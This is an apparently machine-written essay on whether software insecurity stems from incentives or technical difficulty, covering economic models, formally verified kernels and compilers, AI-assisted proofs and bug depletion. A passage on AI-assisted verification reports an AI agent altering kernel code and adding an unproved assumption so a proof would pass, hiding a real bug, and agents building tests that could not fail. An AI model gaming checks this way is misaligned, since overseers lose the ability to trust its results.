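# Whether Persistent Insecurity Comes from Incentives or from Technical Difficulty, in Software and in AI

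## The two explanations and how evidence can separate them

Software security is the effort to stop programs from doing what their owners forbid, even when someone is trying to make them do it. Engineers have worked on it since at least the early 1970s, with poor results. Thirty years later, *Computer Security in the Real World* (Lampson, 2004) reported that almost all systems in use were still extremely vulnerable to attack. Twenty years after that, *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) opens with a hacking contest in which one man, Manfred Paul, demonstrated working attacks on Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge.

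There are two main explanations for this record. According to the incentive explanation, insecurity persists because those able to reduce it do not bear enough of its cost. According to the difficulty explanation, it would persist even if they bore the full cost, because nobody knows an affordable way to remove it. A regulator who accepts the incentive explanation will want to shift losses onto software companies, while a research funder who accepts the difficulty explanation will pay for new methods and expect liability to raise prices more than it improves security. In a similar dispute about artificial intelligence, some people blame unsafe systems on companies in a hurry, and others blame the lack of any known method for making such systems reliably do what their developers intend. The evidence starts with software because it has the longer record.

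### A flaw, an exploit and a patch

In 2018 Google released a version of Android with a tool called Markup for cropping pictures. In 2023 security researchers found that the tool left data from the cropped-out part of a picture in the file. A user who cropped the number out of a photo of a credit card and sent the picture to a stranger might have sent the number too.

The mistake in Markup is a *vulnerability*, a flaw that lets an attacker make a system do something its owner forbids. A program that recovers the missing part of the picture is an *exploit*, a working method of using the vulnerability. A *patch* is a change to the software that removes the flaw, in this case by making Markup really delete the data. A patch protects only the people who install it, and this one could not protect pictures already sent. While nobody at Google knew of the flaw, it was a *zero-day*, a vulnerability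 unknown to those who could fix it. It now has an entry, or *CVE*, in the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities, numbered CVE-2023-21036.

Böhme uses the case to argue that some behaviour becomes a security flaw only in hindsight. It seems obvious now that cropping must destroy data, but nobody had made sure of it before 2023. A believer in the incentive explanation could argue instead that the customer whose card number leaked bore the loss, so Google had little reason to pay somebody to look inside a cropped file. The facts fit both explanations, as would a thousand similar cases, so counts of vulnerabilities do not settle which one is right.

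### The incentive explanation

The best-known statement of the incentive explanation is *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson. Anderson opposed the common view that better technical measures would solve the problem, and argued that insecurity is "at least as much due to perverse incentives". This claim is more careful than its later reputation suggests, because it allows that technical causes could account for up to half of the problem. Anderson did not base it on measurements.

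A few years later, in *The Economics of Information Security*, Anderson and Moore restated the claim in terms of frequency, saying that bad incentives cause security failures at least as often as bad design does. They added that most commercial software contains flaws that "could easily have been prevented", and that vendors who are capable of writing more secure software have little incentive to do so. This is the strongest form of the incentive explanation, and it depends heavily on the flaws having been easy to prevent.

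As a general rule, Anderson expects trouble wherever the party who could protect a system is not the one who suffers when it fails. He applied this rule to cash-machine fraud, whose pattern followed each country's liability rules, and to medical payment systems, which fail to protect patients' privacy when insurers pay for them and want the data. Two ideas from economics explain how this mismatch arises and why the market does not correct it.

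One is the *externality*, a cost that falls on someone other than the party whose choice causes it. In 2000 attackers took over large numbers of other people's computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. Anderson reports the economist Hal Varian's observation that a computer's owner might happily spend $100 on anti-virus software to protect herself, but would be unlikely to spend even $1 to keep her machine from being used to attack Amazon. Anderson and Moore compare the result to air pollution. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) calls the outcome "rational underinvestment" relative to what would be best for society.

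The other idea is *asymmetric information*, a market condition in which sellers know the quality of a product and buyers do not. Anderson explains it with an example from the economist George Akerlof. A town has 200 used cars for sale. A hundred are good and worth $3,000 each, and the other hundred are troublesome "lemons" worth $1,000 each. The sellers know which is which, but the buyers cannot tell, so they offer the average, $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price. Once the buyers notice that only lemons are on offer, the price falls to $1,000. Similarly, a software company that spends money on security cannot recover it in the price, because customers cannot tell its product from a careless rival's.

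The usual remedy is to have an expert inspect the product. Anderson was sceptical of how this worked under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating product security, because the vendor pays for the evaluation and can choose whichever laboratory will be most lenient. The same problem appears in a more recent model from the Bank of Canada, *Cyber Risk and Security Investment* (2024). Clients cannot observe how much a firm spends on protecting them, so the firm spends too little. A regulator can correct this by setting a minimum level of spending or by shifting losses from clients to firms.

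The used-car story fits software imperfectly because, as Anderson and Moore concede, even the vendor often does not know how secure its product is. They count this as one more reason for vendors not to invest. But part of the reason neither buyers nor vendors can judge a program's security is technical, since nobody has a good way to measure it. The incentive explanation therefore relies here partly on technical difficulty.

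Markets do provide some incentive to invest in security. NSTAC (2024), a committee that advises the US president on telecommunications and national security, found that market incentives had produced real investment in many sectors and had forced attackers to become more skilled. But it objected that markets are not designed to reach the level of protection that national security requires.

### The difficulty explanation

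According to the difficulty explanation, software companies would still ship vulnerable software even if they bore all their customers' losses. Böhme gives the most thorough recent argument for this, and concludes that we must assume any sufficiently large system has exploitable flaws.

The makers of a secure program have to know everything that it must never do, and the Markup case shows how they can miss something. They have to express each prohibition precisely enough for a machine to check or enforce it. The check applies to a description of the program, but an attacker targets the program itself, running on a physical processor with quirks that the description leaves out. The makers must also trust the tools that translate their code and the hardware that runs it, any of which may contain flaws. An attacker needs a gap at only one of these points.

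Even *formal verification*, a machine-checked proof that a program meets a written specification, does not rule out every attack. Böhme's example is seL4, the small core of an operating system. Researchers proved that it keeps data confidential, but some years later the Spectre attack recovered secrets from tiny differences in the processor's timing, which the proof did not cover.

Böhme also appeals to mathematical limits such as Rice's theorem, which says that no procedure can decide every interesting question about the behaviour of every program. These limits show less than they might seem to, because a company needs to secure only its own program, and Böhme himself grants that theoretical limits have never stopped practical progress.

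The more ordinary form of the argument is that systems are large and people make mistakes. The National Research Council's *At the Nexus of Cybersecurity and Public Policy* (2014) attributes most security problems to the nature of information technology, the complexity of the systems and the fallibility of the people who use them, and predicts no permanent solution in the foreseeable future. Anderson accepted much of this. In a calculation in his 2001 paper, a part-time attacker beats a defender who has thousands of times the attacker's resources, because the two find different bugs.

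*Memory-safety errors* show how hard it can be to tell which explanation a flaw supports. In these bugs, which are common in the programming languages C and C++, a program reads or writes memory that it should not. According to Böhme, they make up 80% of the vulnerabilities that attackers exploit in practice. Languages that prevent most of these errors exist, so in one sense the remedy is known, but someone would have to rewrite the large amount of old code still in use.

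The definition of the difficulty explanation needs the word "affordable" because perfect security is available to anyone who will give up enough for it. Lampson (2009) points out that a computer connected to no network is probably secure enough for most purposes, but not very useful. People give up usefulness for security, and Lampson thinks that most of what they give up is their time, spent on passwords, warnings and workarounds.

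Lampson holds both explanations. In 2009 he wrote that complicated systems always have bugs, and a few pages later that the root cause is economics, since nobody knows what security costs or what the lack of it costs. His 2004 article combines the two, arguing that security is expensive to set up and a nuisance to run, so people work out how little of it they can get away with. The expense fits the difficulty explanation, and people's decision to do the minimum fits the incentive explanation. Most serious writers take a similar middle position, and the useful question is how much insecurity would go away if incentives alone were fixed.

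### The counterfactual test

We can separate the two explanations by asking how much insecurity would remain if technical knowledge stayed at its present level but the party that could reduce the insecurity bore the whole loss from it. Incentives explain the part that would disappear, and the rest persists because nobody knows how to remove it at a price worth paying.

The National Research Council similarly divided the gap between American defences and the threats against them into two parts. Part 1 would close if everyone used the best practices already known, and the Council judged the obstacles to this to be mainly non-technical. Part 2 would remain even then, and closing it would require new knowledge. Unlike the counterfactual test, Part 1 overstates what better incentives could achieve, because some known practices cost more than the losses they prevent, and a firm that bore all the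 losses itself would still not use them.

A small model makes the test concrete. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, consider a firm deciding how much to spend on protecting one body of information, such as a customer list. Let *v* be the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra, and *L* the loss if it does. In the simplest case of one formula that they study, spending *z* dollars lowers the chance of a breach from *v* to

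*v* / (*az* + 1)

where *a* measures how much protection a dollar buys. At *a* = 0.00001, the first $100,000 cuts the chance of a breach in half, and the second $100,000 only brings it down to a third of where it began. At *a* = 0.000001, halving the chance costs $1 million. The constant *a* thus stands for the state of technical knowledge, and a smaller *a* means that security is harder.

Now let the firm bear only a share *s* of the loss, with outsiders bearing the rest. It will choose *z* to make its own expected loss plus its spending as small as possible:

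*sL* × *v* / (*az* + 1) + *z*

It keeps spending until the last dollar saves it exactly one dollar, which happens when *az* + 1 equals the square root of *avsL*. If the first dollar would save it less than a dollar, it spends nothing.

Suppose an attack is certain, *v* is 0.5 and the loss is $10 million. If the firm bears all of the loss and *a* is 0.00001, *avsL* is 50 and its square root is about 7.07. The firm therefore spends about $607,000 and faces a breach probability of 0.5 / 7.07, or 7.1%. The other cases are calculated the same way.

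| How hard security is | Share of the loss the firm bears | What the firm spends | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0.00001 | 20% | about $216,000 | 15.8% |
| *a* = 0.00001 | 100% | about $607,000 | 7.1% |
| *a* = 0.000001 (ten times harder) | 20% | $0 | 50% |
| *a* = 0.000001 (ten times harder) | 100% | about $1.24 million | 22.4% |

The values of *v*, *L* and *a* are invented for illustration. Gordon and Loeb also derived the model behind the formula without using any data, according to *Quantitative Cyber-Security*, a set of university lecture slides from the CSU Cybersecurity Center. Only the pattern in these numbers is of interest.

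Low security spending can look like neglect when difficulty is part of its cause. An inspector would call the firm that spends nothing negligent, because it runs an even chance of a $10 million breach. Yet the same firm, bearing the same fifth of the loss, would spend $216,000 if security were ten times easier. It spends nothing because, at the current price of protection, its first dollar would save it just one dollar and every later dollar would save less. Anyone who infers bad incentives from small security budgets, as writers on the subject often do, risks mistaking some of the effect of difficulty for carelessness.

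Similarly, a sharp drop in breaches after a new liability law does not show that security was easy all along. Moving the whole loss onto the firm lowers the chance of a breach by 8.7 percentage points where security is easier and by 27.6 points where it is harder. Even after the larger drop, a breach remains more likely in the harder case.

The model also gives a reason not to expect a single figure for the share of insecurity that incentives cause. For the firm with a 50% chance of a breach, correcting incentives alone lowers that chance by 27.6 points, and making security ten times easier alone lowers it by 34.2 points. Doing both lowers it by only 42.9 points, not the sum of 61.8, because each change removes some of the risk that the other would have removed. Anyone who says how much insecurity is due to incentives therefore has to state what they are holding fixed, which in the counterfactual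 test is knowledge.

Breach rates alone cannot identify the cause. Whenever the firm spends anything on security, its chance of a breach equals the square root of *v* / (*asL*), so *a* and *s* affect it equally. Starting from the first row of the table, the chance falls to 7.1% whether the firm bears five times as much of the loss or security becomes five times easier. But spending rises from $216,000 to $607,000 in the first case and falls to about $121,000 in the second, so an investigator who can also see budgets is much better placed to tell the two causes apart.

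Some of the model's assumptions favour the incentive explanation. Gordon and Loeb assume that enough money can bring the chance of a breach arbitrarily close to zero. On the strongest form of the difficulty explanation this is false, since no sum will remove a flaw that nobody can find. They also mention a variant in which spending cannot reduce part of the risk. If that part is 10 of the 50 percentage points, a firm that bears the whole loss, with *a* at 0.00001, ends with a breach probability of about 16.3%. That is slightly higher than for the first firm in the table, which bears only a fifth of the loss but has no irreducible risk.

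Gordon and Loeb also use a different formula, in which very exposed information is very expensive to protect, and find that the best policy can be to leave it unprotected. In one of their examples, with a potential loss of $400,000, a firm should spend nothing on protection when the chance of a successful attack is below about 10% or above about 70%.

They prove for both formulas that a firm should never spend more on security than about 37% of the loss it expects. Even under perfect incentives, a sensible firm therefore leaves some risk in place. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015), in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms*, extend the result to losses that fall on outsiders. Taking those losses into account should raise a firm's spending by at most 37% of the outsiders' expected loss. In the example above, that ceiling is about $1.5 million,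 and the increases of $391,000 and $1.24 million are both below it. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2016), in *Investing in Cybersecurity*, cite work that extends the rule to many more formulas and other work showing that it fails when certain assumptions do not hold. The original model also leaves out catastrophic losses and treats the threat as fixed, although real attackers change their methods when defences improve.

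### Observations that would favour each explanation

Nobody can run the counterfactual test on a whole economy, but some organisations already come close to the conditions it describes. They bear most of their own losses, know that attackers want what they have and can pay for good people. If these organisations are rarely breached, that suggests motive and money are enough, which supports the incentive explanation. Repeated breaches through previously unknown flaws would support the difficulty explanation. Breaches through old flaws with a patch available are harder to interpret. They may mean that the staff who install patches did not share the organisation's motive, or that patching thousands of machines without breaking anything is hard in itself.

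This evidence has two limitations. A bank may bear its own losses but run software from a vendor that bears none of them, so the bank's breaches partly reflect the vendor's incentives. Organisations with the most to lose also attract the most capable attackers, so a breach at one of them is better evidence of what a determined opponent can do than of what ordinary criminals could do to an ordinary firm with the same defences.

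Changes in incentives offer a more direct comparison. When a law, a court or a company's management shifts losses onto people who can prevent them, and knowledge stays roughly the same, the incentive explanation predicts more spending and fewer successful attacks. If spending rises but attacks continue at a similar rate, technical difficulty is limiting what the money achieves. A count of reported vulnerabilities is an inadequate measure of success. Böhme observes that the number of known flaws in a system may reflect its importance more than its insecurity, since people search hardest where there is most to gain. A reform that pays people to look for flaws can therefore raise the count while making the software safer.

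Even if a large remainder survives and software really is hard to secure, past incentives may have caused some of that difficulty. According to Anderson, engineers had understood by the early 1970s that if the security-critical part of a system is small enough, they can find the bugs in it. He did not expect the makers of the dominant platforms to adopt that design, because it would make life harder for the outside developers whose applications they needed. If he was right, the counterfactual test counts some effects of past incentives as difficulty, because a company that became liable tomorrow would still have to work with the code it has inherited. Over twenty years the answer could be different, because companies that expect to pay for breaches might choose simpler designs from the start. Difficulty that comes from the nature of large programs would remain however long the incentives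 had been right.

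## How hard secure software is when nobody is cutting corners

It is mathematically impossible to build a tool that can read any program and report, without mistakes, whether an attacker could misuse it. But if companies bore the whole loss from flaws in their software, most of the remaining insecurity would come from the work needed to check large programs and from dangers that checking the code can't reveal.

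### Why no tool can find every flaw

Consider a single kind of flaw, the out-of-bounds write, in which a program stores data past the end of the memory reserved for it. Suppose someone builds a perfect checker, which takes any program, always finishes, and always reports correctly whether the program will write out of bounds. Pick an arbitrary program *P* and construct a second program, *Q*, that works in two steps:

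1. *Q* runs *P* inside a simulator that keeps all of *P*'s own writes within bounds.
2. If *P* finishes, *Q* writes one byte past the end of an array.

*Q* writes out of bounds if and only if *P* eventually halts, so the perfect checker could determine whether *P* halts by checking *Q*. Since *P* could be any program, the checker would solve the *halting problem*, which is to decide for every program whether it eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. If one could, a programmer could write a second program that ran the first on the second's own text and then did the opposite of the prediction. The second program would loop forever if the prediction was "halts" and stop if it was "runs forever", so either prediction would be wrong.

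*Rice's theorem* extends this argument beyond memory to what Böhme calls all non-trivial semantic properties of programs. A semantic property concerns what a program does rather than how its text looks, and a non-trivial one holds for some programs but not others. "Never sends a customer's data to a stranger" is one such property. The proof uses the same trick. If an endless, silent loop lacks the property and some program *R* has it, then a program that silently runs *P* and then behaves like *R* has the property only if *P* halts. If the endless loop has the property, the same argument works on the property's opposite.

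In the 1980s Fred Cohen proved a similar result for computer viruses, programs that copy themselves into other programs. For any virus detector, someone can write a program that runs the detector on itself, then spreads if the detector reports it clean and does nothing if the detector reports a virus, so the detector is wrong about that program either way.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorems rule out a checker that is always right about every program, but a company can get what it needs from one that is sometimes wrong or that handles only some programs.

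Engineers can restrict the programs they write. A language can insert a test before each write to memory and stop the program if the write would be out of bounds, as memory-safe languages do in many cases, so nobody has to predict whether a bad write would happen. Engineers can also build only systems with a finite number of states, which makes questions about their behavior decidable in principle. But the number of states typically grows exponentially with the number of components. Ten components with ten states each have ten billion combinations, and twenty have a hundred billion billion.

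A company can also accept a checker that errs in only one direction. A checker that may reject some safe programs can reject every unsafe one, but Böhme warns that developers may overlook a real flaw among the false alarms. *Fuzzing*, or testing with random inputs, errs in the other direction, because the failures it finds are real but it misses others. Years of fuzzing missed a one-line division by zero in Suricata, a program that detects network intrusions. A person reading the code found the flaw, which an attacker could have used to disable the program.

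Finally, engineers can formally verify one particular program by supplying the proof themselves, so that no tool has to find it. In *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, Donaldson (2026) recounts twelve years of working mainly on such methods before he moved to fuzzing. In his experience, they had so little practical effect almost always because of problems of scale. The proofs were too long, the automatic tools too limited, real programming languages too messy and trained people too few. Undecidability causes some of these problems, but most come from the effort that verification takes, which is what the difficulty explanation depends on.

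### How many flaws careful programmers leave

*Defect density* is the number of defects per thousand lines of code. Most counts include only the defects that somebody has found. A proof gives a better count, because whoever writes it must deal with every departure from the specification.

One such count comes from seL4, a formally verified operating-system core. *seL4*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes a kernel of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembler. Student projects and a port to another processor had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before the team began in earnest to prove it correct. The proof uncovered 144 more. The total was about 18 defects per thousand lines, and ordinary use had found only a tenth of them. Although expert programmers had written the code from a precise design that the team had already verified, many of the defects were simple typing errors.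 Many could still have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

Bug density was lower in xv6, a small teaching operating system. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) report finding 10 bugs while proving the 6,657-line xv6 kernel correct, and an eleventh in a text-search program that runs on top of it. The kernel had about 1.5 bugs per thousand lines, a twelfth of seL4's density. The main reason is probably that the seL4 team was examining new code, while students had been using xv6 for years.

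The figure also depends on what counts as a defect. Two of the ten bugs in the xv6 kernel would have let an ordinary program crash the whole system on demand, and counting only those lowers the density to 0.3 per thousand lines. The programming language matters too, but both kernels are written in C, so its effect can't be measured by comparing them. The seL4 team first wrote a prototype in Haskell, a language that prevents most memory errors, and turned it into a detailed design. Checking this design against the more abstract specification led to some 500 changes in the two documents, about half of them because of bugs in the algorithms or the design, which a safer language would not have prevented.

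Even a low density of flaws adds up in a large product. Suppose a well-motivated company does a hundred times better than the 0.3 serious flaws per thousand lines in xv6, and leaves only three per million. A product of 30 million lines would contain 90 of them, and an attacker may need only one. If flaws occur independently, the company would have to reach a rate of one per 43 million lines to have an even chance of shipping none. The hundredfold improvement is invented and two small kernels are a thin basis for the estimate, so the 90 could easily be too high or too low by a factor of ten. Even so, a company that relies on care and testing alone could not plausibly expect to ship a product of that size with no serious flaws.

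### Maximum effort: the seL4 kernel

Besides taking care and testing, the seL4 team wrote proofs connecting the kernel's specification to its code. Donaldson puts these proofs at about 165,000 lines, or 19 lines for each line of C, and the complete development at about 200,000 lines. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) gives the total effort as about 22 person-years. Designing and writing the kernel took a little over two of these, and the proof took about 20, including nine spent on tools and libraries that later projects could reuse.

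*Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), which describes an operating system built on the seL4 kernel, puts the kernel's proof at about 12 person-years and cites an estimate of $350 per line, or roughly $3 million in all. It calls this too expensive for most systems, but $3 million is little for a company that could lose hundreds of millions in a breach. The seL4 team also expected that a second proved kernel of the same kind would take eight person-years, only twice the conventional estimate for building one without proof. Difficulty is therefore a weak excuse for a rich company that leaves a small, stable, critical component unproved.

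Technical difficulty is a much better excuse for insecurity in large systems. According to *Fast, Secure, Adaptable*, proof effort grows with the square of the specification's size. The team spent 11 person-years on the proof work specific to seL4, so a system with a specification ten times as large would need about 1,100 person-years. Ten separate components of seL4's size would need only 110 if engineers could keep the connections between them simple, but members of the seL4 project reported that even the interfaces between parts of their own proof were "rarely small or stable".

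Changing verified software also takes a lot of work. When the seL4 developers added a faster way for programs to reply to each other's messages, they changed less than 5% of the code, but repairing the proof took about a person-year. Companies that change their products every week could not work this way.

In return, the team proved that the C code does only what its specification allows, whatever programs run on top of it. As long as the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel therefore never crashes, enters an endless loop or overflows a buffer. Later proofs covered integrity and confidentiality, and on some processors the proofs extend to the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

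seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining assumptions. On ARM processors, users have to trust about 340 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines that start the kernel. They must also trust the hardware and the low-level code that manages its caches and address translation. Devices that can write directly to memory could overwrite the kernel, so their drivers need proofs of their own. The confidentiality proof does not cover leaks through timing, such as Spectre. Everything above the kernel, including most of what people think of as an operating system, lies outside the proof altogether.

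### Testing a proved program: CompCert

Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, make it possible to check from outside whether proof makes a difference. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the code it generates behaves as the source program does. Donaldson reports that the compiler is about 6,000 lines long and the correctness proof 32,000.

Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert alongside ordinary compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. Their tool Csmith generates random but valid C programs. If two compilers translate the same program and the results behave differently, at least one compiler is wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested both crashed and silently produced wrong code at some point. According to a passage from the paper quoted in *a clever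 way to find compiler bugs* (2019), by early 2011 the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, after about six years of processor time.

CompCert has had bugs, some of which could produce wrong code without warning, according to Monniaux and Boulmé's *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022). CompCert's proof removed errors from the part it covered, but *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) describes bugs outside that part, where the proof could not catch them. In one, CompCert printed a rarely used instruction incorrectly. In two others, the formal description of an operation left out the fact that it overwrites some of the processor's temporary storage.

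Testing also improved the compilers that had not been proved correct. Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, later ran a million random programs through CompCert and found no problem, while the widely used compiler GCC mistranslated one. In another million, neither CompCert nor GCC nor a third compiler, Clang, made a detectable mistake. But a new generator Regehr tried exposed simple arithmetic errors in GCC and in LLVM, the system on which Clang is built. He concluded that any new generator was likely to find bugs that Csmith could not. *EMI Testing*, by Su, Afshari and colleagues, reports that another method found more than 1,000 bugs in GCC and LLVM in three years. When one kind of test stops finding bugs, there may therefore still be some that a different kind would find.

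Some buyers with a lot to lose do pay for the stronger assurance. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes a control system for nuclear plants that uses CompCert without the extensions that nobody has proved correct. It cites tests in which CompCert's bug rate was orders of magnitude lower than that of ordinary compilers. Regehr's second million test programs showed no gap, so the size of the advantage depends heavily on the test.

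### What AI has done to the cost of proof

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the rarity of verified software more to the need to write proofs by hand than to any limit of the theory. That need is shrinking because language models are good at proposing proofs. Nobody has to trust the model, because a conventional program checks each proof and rejects invalid ones.

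*VeruSAGE-Bench* (late 2025) measured the cost of individual proof tasks for systems code written in Rust. With a customised set of prompts, OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 56% of the tasks at an average of $0.52 each. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded more often, but it took about 15 minutes per task and probably cost too much for many developers.

By autumn 2026 Kaashoek and Zeldovich had used AI agents to prove a whole kernel. Their work invites comparison with the original seL4 project.

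| | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines of C, 600 of assembler | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Proof development | about 200,000 lines | about 1.6 million lines |
| Effort | about 22 person-years | 102 days, by two researchers with AI agents |
| Hardware detail | one processor core; address translation and caches assumed correct | several cores, interrupts, address translation and devices modelled |
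| Missing from the theorem | assembly code, start-up code, compiler (later removed for some processors) | leaks between programs; any guarantee that programs make progress |

The AI subscriptions cost less than $3,000, not counting rented computers or the researchers' time, which was probably worth far more. Even if both researchers worked all 102 days, they spent little more than half a person-year. But they are experts who designed the proof's structure themselves, sent the agents about 6,000 instructions, and built on earlier tools, so a less experienced team should not expect the same result.

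Maintenance also took less effort. After a typical change to xv6, an agent repaired the proof in 35 minutes, and the worst case took about 12 hours. Most of these repairs were needed because code had moved to new addresses, so they were easier than the change that took the seL4 team a person-year.

The new method introduces its own problems. An agent that could not complete one proof altered the kernel's code and added an unproved assumption, which hid a real bug. Late in the project, the researchers learned that their crash-recovery theorem was empty because it assumed that every restart began with a fresh disk. An agent had recorded this in a long design document that they had not read in full. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) reports similar trouble with agents that built checkers for other software. One of their tests could not fail because the file names were wrong and it compared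 no files.

Nobody has yet shown that these methods work on millions of lines of code. If they do, incentives will explain more of the remaining insecurity and technical difficulty less, because the lack of an affordable method can't explain a flaw that a company could have excluded for a few thousand dollars. Affordable methods may already exist for small components with clear specifications.

### What a proof cannot supply

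Making proofs easier to produce does not help when the specification is wrong. Donaldson points out that a proof checker cannot catch a mistake in the statement it is checking. In xv6, a request to kill process number 0 marked an unused slot in the system's process table, so a later, unrelated program died as soon as it started. This broke none of the kernel's internal rules. Kaashoek and Zeldovich noticed it because an accurate description of the behaviour looked strange. If they had used that description as the specification, the proof would have succeeded despite the bug.

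Specifications are also long and hard to read. The theorem about what xv6 prints on its console depends on 4,627 lines of the project's own definitions, more than two-thirds the size of the kernel, plus a processor model of about 21,000 lines. Böhme says that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed a week to understand seL4's correctness proof well enough to prepare two lectures on it.

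The lack of a clear definition of secure design limits what incentives can do. In *A Research Ecosystem for Secure Computing*, Bliss, Gordon and colleagues (2020) think completely secure systems will probably never be attainable, and ask how a policy maker could reward secure design without such a definition. A regulator can penalise a company after a breach, but the company still has to work out beforehand what its software must prevent.

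Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together. Böhme describes an attack on programs that mix C and Rust. The C code had a defence that kept attackers from redirecting the program's execution, and the Rust code had protection against memory errors. The attackers corrupted memory through the C code and then redirected execution in the Rust code, which lacked the C code's defence. A proof can catch such conflicts if it covers both components. In the xv6 operating system, two routines for sending text to the console each passed their own proof, and the researchers did not find that the routines could overflow a shared buffer until they combined the proofs. Commercial products combine code from many suppliers, and usually nobody is in a position to write a proof that covers all of it.

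Every proof about software also relies on a description of the hardware, and the description can be wrong. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found an error in the formal model of the RISC-V processor that would have let one core restore memory access that another had just withdrawn. They then ran 77 tests comparing their model of the whole machine with existing implementations and found 35 discrepancies, some of them harmless. The physical chip may also have faults that no model includes. A bug called Zenbleed in one generation of AMD processors let anyone who could run certain instructions on a machine read sensitive data belonging to other programs on it. Böhme also cites a study of two security architectures for small devices, both with formal proofs. The researchers identified nine assumptions behind the proofs and exploited each one in a successful attack.

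A proof also can't protect users from deception. A verified browser would still send a bank password to a criminal's website if the user typed it there, because an authorised person had asked it to. A company that bore the loss could prevent some frauds by paying for warnings or for login methods with no password to steal. But no program could check that users are never fooled, since that depends on what they believe rather than on what the software does.

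## Whether finding and fixing bugs uses up the supply

Even careful programmers leave flaws in any large product. A company can keep looking for them after release, but how much this helps depends on how many there are. Security researchers call vulnerabilities *sparse* if fixing one noticeably reduces what an attacker can find, and *dense* if there are so many that fixing one makes almost no difference. In a 2017 USENIX column, Dan Geer and Jon Callas wrote that the fundamental question about vulnerabilities is whether they are sparse or dense. If they are sparse, a company that bears the losses from its own flaws can buy security by paying people to search for them, but if they are dense, the money achieves little, as the difficulty explanation predicts.

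### Anderson's million bugs

Anderson's calculation that a part-time attacker can beat a much richer defender assumes a dense supply of bugs. In his example, a large product has 1,000,000 bugs, and finding any particular one takes a billion hours of testing on average. The attacker tests for 1,000 hours a year and the defender for 10 million.

In Anderson's example, there are a million bugs and a tester finds one every 1,000 hours, so an attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds one bug a year. Anderson says the defender finds 100,000 and so has a 10% chance of having found the attacker's bug. But the defender's ten million hours should yield only about 10,000 bugs, or 1% of the total. That lowers the chance to 1%, which makes the defender's position even worse than Anderson's figures suggest. The printed figures would fit a defender with 100 million hours.

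But the result depends on how much testing both sides do, and not only on the ratio between them. After *H* hours of testing, the chance that a tester has missed a given bug is

*e*^(−*H* / 1,000,000,000)

Suppose automation gives both sides 1,000 times as many hours. The defender's chance of missing a given bug falls to *e*^(−10), or 0.0045%.

| | Anderson's inputs | 1,000 times the hours |
|---|---|---|
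| Attacker's hours | 1,000 | 1 million |
| Defender's hours | 10 million | 10 billion |
| Bugs the attacker finds | 1 | about 1,000 |
| Bugs the defender misses | about 990,000 | about 45 |
| Bugs the attacker finds and the defender misses | about 1 | 0.045 |

The defender still has 10,000 times the attacker's resources, but now the attacker will probably end the year with nothing usable. This assumes everyone installs every fix and nobody adds new bugs.

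It also describes only the end of the year. If both sides start searching on the same day, then after five weeks the attacker has found about 100 bugs, and the defender has not yet found about 37 of them. A sudden increase in searching can therefore make a product less safe at first, even if it eventually makes the product much safer.

The calculation also assumes that every bug is equally easy for both sides to find. If 1% of the bugs are instead a thousand times harder to find with the defender's tools but no harder with the attacker's, the defender misses about 9,900 of these, and the attacker finds about ten of them. A defender who relies on a single method can find every bug that method can detect and still be vulnerable. Similarly, new test generators kept finding compiler bugs after Csmith had stopped finding them.

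Anderson pointed out that even if only 1% of the bugs matter for security, an attacker with about 100 helpers could still find one a year. He also suggested that a single change might remove many bugs at once, as when a new compiler prevents a whole class of memory errors. This is a more promising way to use up the supply, because nobody has to find the bugs one by one.

### What the records of older software show

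Rescorla's 2004 paper *Is finding security holes a good idea?* tested for signs of depletion. If finding vulnerabilities uses them up, people should find fewer in a given version of a program as it gets older. Rescorla used the May 2003 edition of ICAT, a public index of vulnerabilities that the US standards institute NIST maintained. He selected programs with at least 20 recorded vulnerabilities and dated each vulnerability to the release of the earliest version it affected. After he removed faulty records, 1,391 vulnerabilities remained.

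Rescorla first examined four programs separately, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, and found no reliable decline in the rate of discovery for any of them. He then grouped the vulnerabilities by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. He also pooled all the data, which exaggerates depletion because recent programs cannot yet have old vulnerabilities. Even so, the fitted curve implies that finding half of the vulnerabilities takes about 2.8 years, though the text gives 2.5 years in one place and about 3.5 in another. Rescorla concluded that the data were consistent with no depletion at all.

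Rescorla's data could not rule out substantial depletion either. The four programs had between 39 and 111 vulnerabilities each, too few to reveal a moderate trend, and his best estimates sloped downwards for three of the four programs and for all four years. He also had no independent measure of how hard people were searching. If more people joined the search every year, a constant number of finds would mean each one took more work.

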